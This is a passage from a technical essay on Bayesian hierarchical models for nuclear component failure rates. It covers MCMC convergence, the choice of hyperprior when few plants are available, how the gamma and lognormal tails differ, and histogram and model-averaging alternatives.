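3. Propose a small random change to a and b. Compare the new and old values by multiplying the hyperprior by the gamma densities of the current rates. If the new product is larger, accept the change. If it is smaller, accept with a probability equal to the ratio of the two products.
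4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many thousands of times and discard the early draws, which still depend on the starting values.

The remaining draws of λ₀ are a sample from plant 0's posterior distribution. To get the predictive distribution for a new unit, the analyst draws one more rate from the gamma population at each repetition. The ratio in step 3 assumes that upward and downward changes of the same size are equally likely to be proposed.

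A chain can move so slowly that its draws misrepresent the posterior. Kelly and Atwood used the program WinBUGS to run two chains on the 23 loss-of-power records. After 100,000 repetitions the chains still covered different ranges, and their estimates still differed significantly after more than a million. The cause was a correlation of 0.98 between a and b. The data determine the population mean a/b fairly well but constrain the spread much less, so the plausible pairs of a and b lie along a narrow diagonal strip, and a sampler that changes one value at a time can take only short steps.

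Kelly and Atwood solved the problem by specifying the same gamma distribution with its mean and its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. These two quantities are nearly independent, and the chains converged within a couple of thousand iterations. Kelly and Smith note that convergence is rarely difficult in risk assessment except in models of population variability.

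Another remedy, the non-centred form, changes how the model represents the plants' rates. In the centred form of a lognormal population, the sampler draws each log λᵢ directly from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The log rates must lie close to μ when τ is near zero but can spread out when τ is large, so the region the chain must explore is shaped like a funnel. A step size that suits the wide end is far too long for the narrow end. The chain can get stuck in the narrow end or hardly enter it, and its samples then misstate the probability that the plants are alike.

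The non-centred form writes

log λᵢ = μ + τzᵢ

and samples the zᵢ, which have a standard normal distribution whatever the value of τ. The model and its posterior for the rates are the same, but the funnel largely disappears when the plants' records are short. With long records the centred form can be faster. The data then fix each rate closely, so every change in μ or τ requires a compensating change in all the zᵢ.

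### When the two methods agree

Kelly and Atwood's hierarchical analysis of the loss-of-power records gave the same mean and 90% range as their empirical Bayes fit. They warn that the two methods do not always agree this closely and that hierarchical ranges tend to be wider.

The two methods give closer results when there are more units. With 120 German plants and the same mix of counts, the Kass and Steffey correction would widen the standard deviation for a plant with seven failures by about 3%, compared with 24% when there are twelve plants. Longer records at the same twelve plants would also bring the results closer for those plants, but not much closer for a new one.

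With few units and few failures, a single fit can look precise when the data contain almost no information about the spread. One of the German benchmark sets has three plants with one failure among them in 17,000 hours. The marginal likelihood peaks at a gamma distribution with a shape of about 0.8 and a rate of about 9,000 hours. This peak is only 6% higher than the likelihood with no spread, so the data hardly distinguish the fitted population from one where all plants share a single failure rate.

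Bunea and colleagues list results from four methods for this set and for the twelve plants. The gamma and lognormal two-stage figures come from the ZEDB project. The table gives medians and, in brackets, 90% ranges for the plant of interest, in units of 10⁻⁵ per hour.

| Method | Twelve plants, 18 failures | Three plants, 1 failure |
|---|---|---|
| Vaurio | 6.8 (1.8 to 17) | 22 (2.8 to 76) |
| Two-stage, gamma | 7.0 (3.3 to 13) | 26 (12 to 74) |
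| Two-stage, lognormal | 5.9 (2.0 to 14) | 6.2 (1.1 to 34) |
| Two-stage, histogram | 7.8 (1.1 to 23) | 48 (15 to 93) |

The highest median is 1.3 times the lowest for twelve plants and nearly eight times the lowest for three. Vaurio's medians are close to those of the two-stage gamma model in both sets, while the medians from the two-stage models differ from one another. Averaging over the hyperparameters therefore does not remove the problem of having few units, because the result then depends on the assumed shape and the hyperprior.

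The table also shows that a hierarchical range can be narrower than an empirical Bayes one. ZEDB's gamma calculation allowed b to reach about 232,000 hours. At that value, the plants hardly differ and each plant's rate has little uncertainty. Including such populations in the average reduces the first term of the total variance, and this reduction can be larger than what the second term adds.

The methods differ most when the fitted spread is zero. Empirical Bayes then treats the units as identical, although the data have only failed to show a difference. A hierarchical model with a reasonable hyperprior gives some weight to larger spreads as well as to those at or near zero, so a plant with an unusual record can still have its own rate.

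Comparing accuracy does not settle which method to use. *Performance of empirical Bayes estimation techniques used in probabilistic risk assessment* compares methods by total squared error on simulated data and real nuclear component records. It finds that a nonparametric method, which lets the data determine the population's shape, can have a smaller error than other Bayesian methods. But squared error measures only how close the estimates are to the true rates, and the main problem with a single fit is that it makes the ranges too narrow.

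### Practice at the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory

The choice of method long depended on computing. *Bayesian inference in probabilistic risk assessment* reports that a 1998 tutorial by Nathan Siu and Dana Kelly discussed hierarchical Bayes only briefly and concentrated on Kaplan's procedure and parametric empirical Bayes because of the software and computers of the time.

In 2003 the NRC published its reference work on the subject, the *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (NUREG/CR-6823), by Atwood, LaChance and colleagues. That edition and its errata were still current in May 2024, when Idaho National Laboratory's *Other Documents* listed them among the methods behind the laboratory's updates on operating experience.

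Idaho National Laboratory's data-analysis software, RADS, fits both gamma–Poisson and beta–binomial models by maximum likelihood and then applies the Kass and Steffey correction. *The Empirical Bayes Analysis as Implemented in RADS is Described Below*, from the same laboratory, also explains when to use the method. It says separate estimates are reasonable when there are only two plants. It recommends a population model when the plants differ and setting aside one outlier would only reveal another.

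RADS stops its search when b exceeds the total exposure in the data and reports that the distribution has collapsed to a single point. Past that limit, the prior would count for more hours than all the plants have run, and the range for an individual plant would be narrower than the range from full pooling. The six-plant example fails this check because b grows without limit. The three-plant fit would pass, even though its likelihood is almost flat, because its b of 9,000 hours is below the total exposure of 17,000.

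Kelly and Smith, who developed courses in Bayesian estimation for the NRC, built their 2011 guidebook around Markov chain Monte Carlo instead. The analyst must then specify a hyperprior, and for a set as small as the three German plants, that choice can largely determine the result.

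## Choosing the hyperprior when there are few units

Even if the analyst knows ten plants' failure rates exactly, the spread of the population remains uncertain. If the logarithms of those rates have a sample standard deviation of 1 and the population is lognormal, the usual 95% confidence interval for the between-unit standard deviation τ runs from 0.69 to 1.83. At the lower end, a plant at the 95th percentile of the population fails about 10 times as often as one at the 5th. At the upper end, it fails about 400 times as often. With three plants, the interval runs from 0.52 to 6.3. The data provide little evidence about which values inside these ranges are more credible, so the choice of hyperprior strongly affects the posterior for τ.

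### Improper hyperpriors and the gamma ridge

Analysts who want the data to determine the result often choose a very flat hyperprior. A flat density over all positive numbers is improper, which means that it integrates to infinity instead of one. Improper priors are often harmless. For example, the Jeffreys prior for a single Poisson rate is improper, but the posterior is proper after any amount of operating time because the likelihood falls quickly at high rates. In general, an improper prior gives a proper posterior only if the likelihood falls fast enough wherever the prior has infinite weight.

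With a gamma population, it doesn't. Hold the mean rate m = a/b fixed and let a and b grow together. The variance of the rates is m/b, so it shrinks towards zero and the plants become identical. The likelihood then approaches the probability of the counts under one common rate:

∏ (mTᵢ)^xᵢ e^(−mTᵢ) / xᵢ!

This may be small, but it is never zero, so the likelihood has a ridge that never falls to zero. For the twelve German plants, the ridge levels off at about one eighteenth of the height of the peak at b = 15,300 hours, but it extends over an unbounded range of a and b.

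Bunea and colleagues tested three hyperpriors. The first is uniform in a and b. The second comes from Jeffreys' rule, which sets the density proportional to the square root of the determinant of the information matrix, a measure of how sharply data would determine the parameters. Hora and Iman applied the rule to the gamma population and obtained roughly 1/(b√a). Pörn, for the T-Book, gave the coefficient of variation v = 1/√a a density of 1/v. He gave the expected number of failures in time T, m′ = aT/b, a density of 1/√(m′(1 + m′)). Treating the two as independent and converting back to a and b gives

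1 / (b √(a(a + b/T)))

Substituting a = mb shows how much weight each hyperprior puts on the ridge. The substitution brings in an extra factor of b, so for a given m the weight at b is proportional to b for the uniform hyperprior, 1/√b for Jeffreys and 1/b for Pörn. None of these has a finite total, so all three hyperposteriors are improper. A program gives a finite answer only because it stops at some b = B, and the weight it puts on nearly identical plants grows like B² for the uniform hyperprior, √B for Jeffreys and log B for Pörn.

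### What the cut-off did to the German results

Bunea and colleagues at Delft let b range from 50 to 5,000 hours and a go up to 1. ZEDB's upper limits are much higher, at about 232,000 hours for b and 351 for a. The table gives results for the plant of interest, one of the twelve, in units of 10⁻⁵ per hour.

| Calculation | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delft, uniform | 2.4 | 8.1 | 20.0 |
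| Delft, Pörn | 2.8 | 8.5 | 20.6 |
| Delft, Jeffreys | 2.9 | 8.6 | 20.7 |
| ZEDB, gamma | 3.3 | 7.0 | 13.0 |

Within the Delft limits, the choice of hyperprior moves the median by only 6%. Changing the program and limits has a larger effect because it changes how large b can be. With 24,000 hours at each plant, the weight on the population mean is at most 17% in the Delft run, so the estimate stays close to the plant's own record. In the ZEDB run, the weight can reach 91%, which allows almost full pooling and gives a narrower range.

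The gap widens with fewer plants. For the three plants with one failure among them, the Delft 5th percentile under Pörn's hyperprior is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, less than a third of ZEDB's 12 × 10⁻⁵. The gap is about the same for a set of six plants. The two programs also use different numerical methods, so the cut-off may not explain all of it. But Roger Cooke and others changed only the cut-offs in a 1995 review of the Swedish method, and Bunea and colleagues report that this moved the median and the 95th percentile by up to a factor of five. In the abstract of their 2005 journal version, Bunea and colleagues call the agreement with ZEDB good, which describes the twelve-plant results better than the three-plant ones.

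### The lognormal case

In a lognormal population, the plants are identical at τ = 0, a finite boundary that the program can reach. For the twelve plants, the likelihood in μ and τ has a visible peak. Bunea and colleagues integrated over a larger rectangle around this peak and got practically the same answer, which they consider a significant argument for the lognormal.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because ZEDB's hyperprior is proportional to 1/τ² and has infinite weight next to zero. Gelman (2006) explains in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* that the data of a hierarchical model can never rule out a spread of τ = 0, so a prior must not put infinite weight there. A program that starts its integration at τ = 0.01 gives the possibility that the plants are nearly identical more than ten times the weight it gets from a program that starts at 0.1.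 The larger rectangle in the Delft test started at 0.1, so the test did not examine values below that. For the three-plant set there was no visible peak, and the likelihood seemed to concentrate at τ = 0.

Jeffreys' rule also gives different lognormal hyperpriors depending on whether the analyst applies it to μ and τ, to the rate's mean and coefficient of variation, to its mean and standard deviation, or to its mean and τ separately. For the twelve plants, the medians from these four versions lie between 5.5 and 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. For the six plants, they range from 2.0 to 7.7 × 10⁻⁵. The lowest figure is hard to believe, since the plant of interest had two of the four failures and the pooled rate is 7.4 × 10⁻⁵, so a numerical error may explain some of the spread. Even without that figure, the six-plant medians differ by a factor of 1.6.

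### A histogram and a homogeneity test

In their paper on the histogram model, Bunea and colleagues recommend avoiding improper hyperpriors unless someone can show that the hyperposterior is proper. Their own hyperprior is a Dirichlet distribution over the heights of the histogram's bars. They give it the weight of zero earlier observations and advise using at most about four bars for 10 to 15 plants, so that the data from the plants can outweigh it.

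A proper hyperprior can still shift the estimate. For the six plants, the bars end at 5 × 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ per hour, and each starts with the same expected probability. The expected rate before any data is therefore 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, three and a half times the pooled rate. The final estimate for the plant of interest, 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, is above both the pooled rate and the plant's own raw rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. The excess can only come from the analysts' placement of the bars and the flat density within them.

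The T-Book's editors have considered avoiding the problem by pooling fully. *Component Reliability in the T-Book* (Olsson, Persson Sunde and Gudmundsson, 2014) reports that the handbook still used its two-stage method, though critics found it hard to follow. Olsson and colleagues propose sorting pumps into finer groups, by reactor type, pumped fluid, operating mode and other features, and pooling each group unless a test shows that its members differ. The test found differences in 1.5% of the new groups.

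When failures are scarce, passing a homogeneity test is weak evidence that components have the same failure rate. In the worked example, four components have two failures between them, both at the same component. Identical components would produce a result at least this uneven 12% of the time, so the group passes at the 5% level. Two failures can't be distributed more unevenly than that, so the group would have passed wherever they occurred. Pooling such a group is equivalent to using a hyperprior with all its weight on τ = 0, which assumes no variation between components.

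### Priors on the between-unit standard deviation

Gelman uses a normal model in which the effects of J groups have standard deviation τ, and he prefers to set the prior on τ itself. When τ is large, the likelihood falls like 1/τ^(J−1), so the posterior has a finite integral only with at least three groups under a uniform prior on τ, or at least four under a uniform prior on τ². Under a uniform prior on log τ, the integral is infinite for any number of groups because it diverges near τ = 0. Pörn's density of 1/v is uniform on log v and has the same problem.

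For years the usual proper prior was an inverse-gamma distribution on τ² with both parameters set to a small number ε, such as 0.001. The result depends on ε whenever small values of τ are plausible, even though the prior looks vague, because the posterior becomes improper in the limit as ε goes to zero. Gelman shows this with data on exam coaching at eight schools. Under a uniform prior, the data support any between-school standard deviation up to about 20 points. Under an inverse-gamma prior with ε = 1, the posterior closely follows the prior, which is concentrated between 0.5 and 5 points.

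Gelman recommends starting with a uniform prior on τ and switching to a half-t prior when there are fewer than about five groups. The half-t is the positive half of a Student t distribution centred at zero. The best-known half-t, the half-Cauchy, has a density proportional to 1/(1 + τ²/A²), where the scale A should be somewhat larger than the spread the analyst expects. When he kept only three of the schools, the uniform prior gave a posterior that extended to implausibly large values, and a half-Cauchy with A = 25 points removed most of that tail.

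Polson and Scott also argue in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter* (2012) that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default. In the simulations in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors gave less biased estimates of the standard deviation in most settings, but inverse-gamma priors generally gave similar coverage with shorter intervals.

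A half-Cauchy prior needs care with failure rates because its tail is long and τ is on a log scale. At τ = 2, the 95th-percentile plant fails about 700 times as often as the 5th-percentile one. A half-Cauchy with a scale of 0.72 puts 22% of its probability above τ = 2, while a half-normal with the same scale puts 0.6% there. Gelman uses the half-normal only with a very large scale, as a substitute for the uniform. He prefers the half-Cauchy because its tail slopes more gently, which allows the data to outweigh the prior. Data from three plants will seldom be strong enough to do that, so a half-normal is the better choice if engineers can rule out a 700-fold difference.

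Penalised complexity priors, which Daniel Simpson and others proposed in 2017, start from the simpler model with τ = 0 and lower the density at a constant proportional rate as the model moves away from it. For τ this gives an exponential distribution. The analyst chooses an upper value U and the probability α that τ exceeds it, which sets the exponential's rate to −ln(α)/U. The density is highest at zero, so the prior favours identical plants, which is a drawback when the aim is to detect a bad plant.

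### Heat-exchanger tubes at three plants

Lewis-Beck, Tian and Meeker (2021), in *Prediction of Future Failures for Heterogeneous Reliability Field Data*, analyse cracking in 300 steam generator tubes at three nuclear plants. Eleven tubes had cracked by the time the oldest plant had run for three years. Earlier analyses of similar data pooled the plants and assumed they shared a known Weibull shape parameter, which determines whether the failure rate rises or falls with age. Lewis-Beck and colleagues let both the shape and the age at which 5% of tubes have cracked vary between plants. Following Gelman's advice for few groups, they gave each between-plant standard deviation a half-t prior with four degrees of freedom.

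They then compared two priors for the typical shape. The weak prior had a 95% range from 0.25 to 12.5. The informative prior had a range from 1 to 2.7, based on the engineering knowledge that wear makes the failure rate rise, which requires a shape above 1. The two priors gave prediction intervals of about the same width, but those from the informative prior were higher, and the difference grew each year. By year ten, the lower limit of the informative prior's 95% interval exceeded 30 tubes, or 10% of the total, which is the most that a heat exchanger can typically lose.

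Engineering knowledge therefore changed the forecast, but the comparison concerns the centre of the population, and three plants provide even less information about its spread. The paper's simulations use five or ten groups, so they don't test the case of three. In those simulations, predictions for single groups were sometimes poor until each group had about ten expected failures, and the three plants together had 11.

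### Eliciting the spread and testing it

Many engineers can say how much worse a bad plant is than a good one, but few have an opinion about τ. Lewis-Beck and colleagues state their priors as 95% ranges for a similar reason. For a lognormal population, an analyst can proceed as follows.

1. Before anyone looks at the counts, ask engineers for R, the failure rate of a plant worse than 95% of its peers divided by that of a plant better than 95% of them. Ask for a value that R is as likely to exceed as not, and for one it has only a 1-in-20 chance of exceeding.
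2. Convert both answers with τ = ln(R)/3.29, and find a prior that fits them.
3. Draw τ from this prior, then rates for several plants, and then failure counts over the plants' actual exposures. Repeat this a few hundred times and show the engineers the simulated records. If many look impossible, change the prior.
4. Fit the real data with the chosen prior, with its scale halved and doubled, and with priors of other shapes. Report all the results.

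Suppose the engineers answer 5 and 100, which correspond to τ = 0.49 and τ = 1.4. A half-normal prior on τ with a scale of 0.72 fits both. Three plants have run long enough for their rates to be known, at 2, 4 and 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and we want to predict the rate of a fourth. With a flat prior on μ, the predictive median for the fourth plant is 4 × 10⁻⁵ whatever the prior on τ, but the upper end of the predictive distribution depends heavily on that prior.

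| Prior on τ | Posterior median of τ | 95th percentile of τ | 95th percentile of the fourth plant's rate (10⁻⁵ per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 12 |
| Exponential, 5% above 1.4 | 0.68 | 1.4 | 18 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.4 | 19 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.72 | 0.78 | 2.1 | 27 |
| Half-normal, scale 1.44 | 0.91 | 2.1 | 34 |
| Uniform | 1.5 | 16 | 5,100 |

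The uniform prior gives a 5% chance that the fourth plant fails more than once every 20 hours, which is implausibly high. With twelve plants and the same sample standard deviation, it would give a 95th percentile of 16 × 10⁻⁵ for the failure rate, similar to the results from more carefully chosen priors.

The other five rows differ by a factor of almost three. If the safety case requires a 95th percentile below 50 × 10⁻⁵, all five meet the limit and the choice of prior hardly matters. If the limit is 20 × 10⁻⁵, the fourth plant passes under three priors and fails under two, so the analyst has to defend the engineers' answers or find records from more plants.

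## How the assumed shape of the population sets its tail

The forecasts for the fourth plant assumed a lognormal population. Another shape fitted to the same three plants could have given a different upper tail. Safety decisions often depend on that tail, because a plant that has not yet run may be among the worst of its kind.

Redundancy makes the worst plants important even when the analyst wants only an average. Suppose a safety system has two identical pumps and fails only if both fail during a mission of t hours. If the pumps have the same failure rate λ and otherwise fail independently, the probability of losing both is about (λt)² when λt is small. Averaged over the population, this is t² times the mean square of the rate:

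mean of λ² = (mean of λ)² + variance of λ

For the German plants, the moment fit gives a failure-rate variance 1.15 times the square of the mean. Double failures are therefore 2.15 times as likely as an analyst would estimate by squaring the mean. If the population follows a gamma distribution, the worst tenth of plants account for about 60% of double failures.

### Two populations with the same mean and variance

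The gamma that matches the twelve German plants has a shape of 0.87 and a rate of 13,900 hours. To match a lognormal to the same mean and variance, the analyst sets

τ² = ln(1 + variance/mean²),  median = mean / √(1 + variance/mean²)

This gives τ = 0.88 and a median of 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The table compares the two populations, in units of 10⁻⁵ per hour.

| Percentile of plants | Gamma | Lognormal |
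|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| 50th | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| 95th | 20 | 18 |
| 99th | 31 | 33 |
| 99.9th | 47 | 64 |

The gamma and lognormal distributions agree closely from the median to the 99th percentile. Beyond that, the gamma density falls roughly like e^(−bλ), while the lognormal density falls more slowly than any exponential. One plant in 6,400 has a failure rate above one per thousand hours under the lognormal, compared with one in 1.7 million under the gamma. In the lower tail, a gamma with a shape below 1 has its highest density at zero, whereas the lognormal density falls to zero there, so the 5th percentiles differ by a factor of almost five.

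The choice between the gamma and the lognormal also matters for systems with more than two redundant pumps. The two populations have the same mean square, so they give the same answer for double failures. For triple failures, the mean of λ³ is 7.1 times the cube of the mean rate under the gamma and 10 times under the lognormal. For quadruple failures, the mean of λ⁴ is 32 times the fourth power of the mean rate under the gamma and 99 times under the lognormal.

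Twelve plants are too few to show which shape is right. If the population were gamma, twelve plants with 24,000 hours each would include on average 5.0 with no failures, 2.8 with one, 1.6 with two and 2.6 with more. If it were lognormal, the averages would be 4.5, 3.3, 1.9 and 2.4. The actual counts in the German data are 5, 2, 3 and 2, which are only 1.09 times as probable under the gamma as under the lognormal. If the gamma were true, it would typically take about 300 plants with records of this length for the counts to favour it by 20 to 1.

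The assumed shapes differ most in the tails, where the failure counts are least informative. A plant at the gamma's 5th percentile has a 95% chance of no failures in 24,000 hours, and one at the lognormal's 5th percentile has a 79% chance, so observing no failures does little to distinguish them. In the upper tail, twelve plants have only a 1.2% chance of including one beyond the population's 99.9th percentile.

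A plant's own record reduces the effect of the assumed shape. The estimate for the plant with seven failures is 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour with either a gamma or a lognormal population. For a plant with no failures, it is 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ with the gamma and 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ with the lognormal.

### Four models on the German data

Bunea and colleagues also list results from the same four models for six plants with four failures in 54,000 hours. The plant of interest had two of those failures in 12,000 hours. The table gives its failure rate in units of 10⁻⁵ per hour.

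| Model, six plants | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaurio | 3.3 | 11 | 27 |
| Two-stage, gamma | 12 | 17 | 34 |
| Two-stage, lognormal | 2.5 | 7.7 | 21 |
| Two-stage, histogram | 7.5 | 21 | 43 |

The next table divides the highest of the four results by the lowest for each of the three data sets.

| Highest result divided by lowest | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
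|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve plants, 18 failures | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Six plants, 4 failures | 4.8 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Three plants, 1 failure | 13 | 7.6 | 2.7 |

In the two smaller sets, the models agree best at the 95th percentile. This helps anyone setting a limit there, but a factor of 2.7 would still change many decisions. The assumed shape is only one reason the results differ. Vaurio's method fits the population once, the gamma calculation depends on its cut-offs, and the histogram depends on where its bars end.

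Kelly and Atwood test this more cleanly by changing the shape while keeping the data and method the same. For the 23 loss-of-power records, the change has little effect. The mean rises from 0.09 to 0.10 events per year, and the upper end of the 90% range rises from 0.20 to 0.24.

In their second data set, collected by Meng Yue and Tsong-Lun Chu, failure rates of digital control equipment vary by orders of magnitude from source to source. A gamma population gives a median of 0.011 and a 95th percentile of 0.43, in the units of the data. A lognormal with wide hyperpriors gives 0.007 and 0.55. The 5th percentiles differ by a factor of almost a thousand, because the gamma can represent such large differences only by concentrating probability near zero. The means are 0.09 for the gamma and 1.1 for the lognormal. The lognormal's mean is twice its 95th percentile, so more than 95% of sources would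 have failure rates below the mean.

Kelly and Atwood conclude that the median represents such a population better than the mean. The median is useful for describing a typical source, but a risk model usually adds up expected frequencies, which requires the mean.

### The infinite mean of the lognormal model

The mean of 1.1 depends on the hyperprior. Yue and Chu limited the between-unit standard deviation τ to between 1 and 3.5 and got a mean of 0.29. Kelly and Atwood widened the range to between 0 and 5 and flattened the hyperprior on μ, which raised the mean to 1.1. An upper limit on τ above 5 would raise the mean further, and with no upper limit it would be infinite.

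To see why, suppose the logarithms of n plants' rates are known, with average ȳ and sum of squared deviations S. With a flat prior on μ, the posterior for τ is

p(τ | data) ∝ p(τ) × τ^(−(n−1)) × exp(−S/(2τ²))

For a given τ, the log rate of a new plant has a normal distribution with mean ȳ and variance τ²(1 + 1/n). The 1/n comes from the uncertainty about μ. The mean of the rate itself is therefore

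E[λ_new | τ, data] = exp(ȳ) × exp((1 + 1/n) τ²/2)

The predictive mean averages this expression over the posterior for τ. For large τ, exp(−S/(2τ²)) is close to 1, so under a flat prior the posterior falls only as a power of τ. The second exponential grows faster than any power, so the average is infinite for any finite number of plants. A half-Cauchy or an exponential prior makes the posterior fall faster, but the average is still infinite.

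Statisticians in other fields have met the same problem. *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty* (2009) fits a lognormal to the sizes of banks' losses using constant priors, which give the variance a posterior with the same power-law tail. Fabrizi and Trivisano (2012), in *Bayesian Estimation of Log-Normal Means with Finite Quadratic Expected Loss*, point out that the posterior for a lognormal mean has no finite moments under many popular priors for the variance. They propose a generalised inverse Gaussian prior, whose density falls exponentially as the variance grows.

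A half-normal prior on τ has the same kind of tail. With scale s, it multiplies the posterior by exp(−τ²/(2s²)), so for large τ the quantity to be averaged behaves like a power of τ times

exp([1 + 1/n − 1/s²] τ²/2)

This shrinks if s is less than √(n/(n + 1)), which is 0.87 for three plants and approaches 1 as the number of plants grows. If the analyst has failure counts instead of known rates, only the powers of τ change, so the limit on s stays the same if at least one plant has had a failure.

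Only two of the six priors compared for the fourth plant give a finite mean. The half-normal with a scale of 0.36 gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the half-normal with a scale of 0.72 gives 7.3 × 10⁻⁵. As the half-normal's scale approaches 0.87, the mean rises to only 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, but above that scale it is infinite. The half-normal with a scale of 1.44, the exponential, the half-Cauchy and the uniform give infinite means but finite 95th percentiles.

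The prior must be even narrower for redundant pumps, because the mean square of the new plant's rate must also be finite. The mean square contains exp(2(1 + 1/n)τ²), which halves the limit on s to 0.43 for three plants. The half-normal prior with a scale of 0.72 therefore gives a finite mean rate but an infinite mean square.

A pump can't fail infinitely often, and the probability of losing two pumps can't exceed one, so the infinite mean shows that the calculation depends on rates the model should have excluded. An analyst can make the answer finite by setting an upper limit on the rate, for instance from the time a repair takes, or by using the exact failure probability instead of λt. But if τ has a long tail, the answer still depends on events near the limit, and the plants' records contain no information about them.

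Software does not reveal the problem, because a Markov chain produces a finite number of draws and their average is always finite, even when the true mean is infinite. The average jumps whenever the chain draws a large τ, so two long runs can agree on the median and the 95th percentile but give quite different means. Kelly and Atwood check whether the hyperprior has cut off the posterior for τ, but this check can also miss the problem, because a part of that posterior with negligible probability can still dominate the mean.

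Even when the population mean is finite, most of it can come from the tail. *Bayesian assessment of the variability of reliability measures* (López Droguett, Groen and Mosleh, 2006) fits a lognormal population to data on motor-operated valves at eight plants. The valves had one failure in 54.3 million hours in total, a pooled rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The mean of the fitted population is 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, almost 70 times higher and not far below the population's 95th percentile of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. One failure is too little evidence to establish that some plants have rates so far above the pooled one, so most of that mean must come from the lognormal shape and the prior on its spread.

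### A histogram instead of a curve

The histogram model of Bunea and colleagues avoids choosing a gamma or a lognormal. The analyst divides the range of possible rates into k cells with fixed boundaries Λ₀ < Λ₁ < … < Λₖ. A plant's rate falls in cell j with an unknown probability qⱼ, and every rate within the cell is equally likely:

P(λ | q) = qⱼ / (Λⱼ − Λⱼ₋₁) for λ in cell j

The hyperprior over the probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two categories:

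P(q₁, …, qₖ) ∝ q₁^(α₁−1) × … × qₖ^(αₖ−1)

Bunea and colleagues interpret αⱼ − 1 as the number of equivalent observations, meaning plants the analyst has in effect already seen in cell j. They set every α to 1, which corresponds to having seen no plants. With that setting, if the rates of n plants were known and rⱼ of them fell in cell j, the probability that a new plant belongs to that cell would be (rⱼ + 1)/(n + k).

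With failure counts, the analyst does not know which cell each plant belongs to, so the exact answer is a sum over every way of assigning n plants to k cells. Ten plants and four cells give 4¹⁰ assignments, or about a million. In 2003, a spreadsheet took ten minutes for seven plants. The model needs no numerical integration and has no cut-off on the spread.

For each plant, the analyst finds the range of failure rates that could plausibly have produced its failure count. One failure in 10,000 hours, for example, gives a range from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ per hour. The analyst sets the histogram's outer boundaries to cover all these ranges, and places the inner boundaries so that, before seeing any data, they would expect about the same number of plants in each cell. Bunea and colleagues report that the results are somewhat sensitive to the number of cells and their boundaries, and they ask for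 better rules for choosing both.

The effect can be large in the upper tail. Suppose the analyst knows the rates of twelve plants, all below 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the last of four cells runs from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. That cell is empty but still has a probability of 1/16, or 6.25%, so the 95th percentile for a new plant lies inside it, at 6 × 10⁻⁴. If the cell ended at 10⁻² instead, the 95th percentile would be 2.4 × 10⁻³, four times higher with the same data. Dividing the empty cell in two would raise its total probability to 2/17.

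The histogram can reproduce a population with two humps, which neither a gamma nor a lognormal can. But it assigns no probability above the last boundary, so the analyst's choice of boundaries determines its forecast for plants worse than any in the data. Bunea and colleagues mention that replacing the flat density inside the cells with a gamma density would keep the calculation exact. The shape of the tail would still be an assumption.

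Another nonparametric method looks for the population that would produce the observed shares of plants with 0, 1, 2 and more failures. If many plants have the same exposure, these shares estimate the Poisson probabilities averaged over the population. *Performance of empirical Bayes estimation techniques used in probabilistic risk assessment* explains that this problem is ill-posed, meaning that small random errors in the counts can produce large errors in the estimated population. Its method adds a penalty for curvature, which makes the fitted population smooth.

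The paper estimates failure rates from US reactor records for 1998–2000 and checks them against records for 2001–2015. The smoothed method had a low overall error, but for motor-driven pumps it did worse than the plant's own raw rate at 33 of 99 plants. The paper warns that the loss of accuracy can be severe for a plant with unusually many failures. Because the overall error depends mostly on ordinary plants, a low value is weak evidence that the upper tail is right.

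### Averaging over several shapes

A two-stage model averages over many gamma or many lognormal curves, so the mixture can have a different shape from any one of them. But as the number of plants grows, the weights concentrate on a single curve of the chosen type, even if that type is wrong.

López Droguett and colleagues show this with a population in which half the plants have a failure rate of 0.001 per hour and half have a rate of 0.01, each observed for 1,000 hours. As the number of plants rises from 10 to 100, the likelihood for a gamma population narrows towards a shape of 0.898 and a rate parameter of 163.3 hours. The analyst therefore becomes more confident in a gamma distribution that has the right mean, 0.0055 per hour, but a variance two thirds too large and the wrong upper tail. This distribution places about 17% of plants above 0.01, where there are none, and its 95th percentile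 is 0.017.

A plot of the counts would show the error here, since half the plants would have about one failure and the other half about ten. When no standard shape is clearly wrong, an analyst can average over several. The analyst gives each shape a starting weight and multiplies it by the probability of the data under that shape. For the twelve German plants, equal starting weights lead to final weights of 52% for the matched gamma population and 48% for the matched lognormal. The 99.9th percentile of the averaged population is 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, between the separate values of 4.7 and 6.4 × 10⁻⁴.

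This calculation fixes each shape's hyperparameters. A full version also averages over them. It needs proper hyperpriors because an improper one can be multiplied by any constant, which would change the weights.

Averaging over several population shapes prevents the analyst from presenting one arbitrary shape as certain. It doesn't give the data more influence on the tail, because each shape's weight depends on how well it fits the bulk of the plants. If one shape in the average has an infinite mean, so does the average, however small that shape's weight. The analyst can include only shapes that someone has thought of, though heavy-tailed and mixture populations, which analysts use for outlying units, can widen the list.

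### Rates worse than any yet observed

Exchangeability alone gives an upper limit on a new plant's failure rate, without any assumed population shape. If the analyst considers twelve plants and a new one exchangeable, each of the thirteen is equally likely to have the highest true rate. The new plant then has a 1 in 13 chance (7.7%) of being worse than all the others, so the worst of the twelve true rates is an upper limit with 92% confidence. A 95% limit of this kind needs 19 plants, and a 99.9% limit needs 999.

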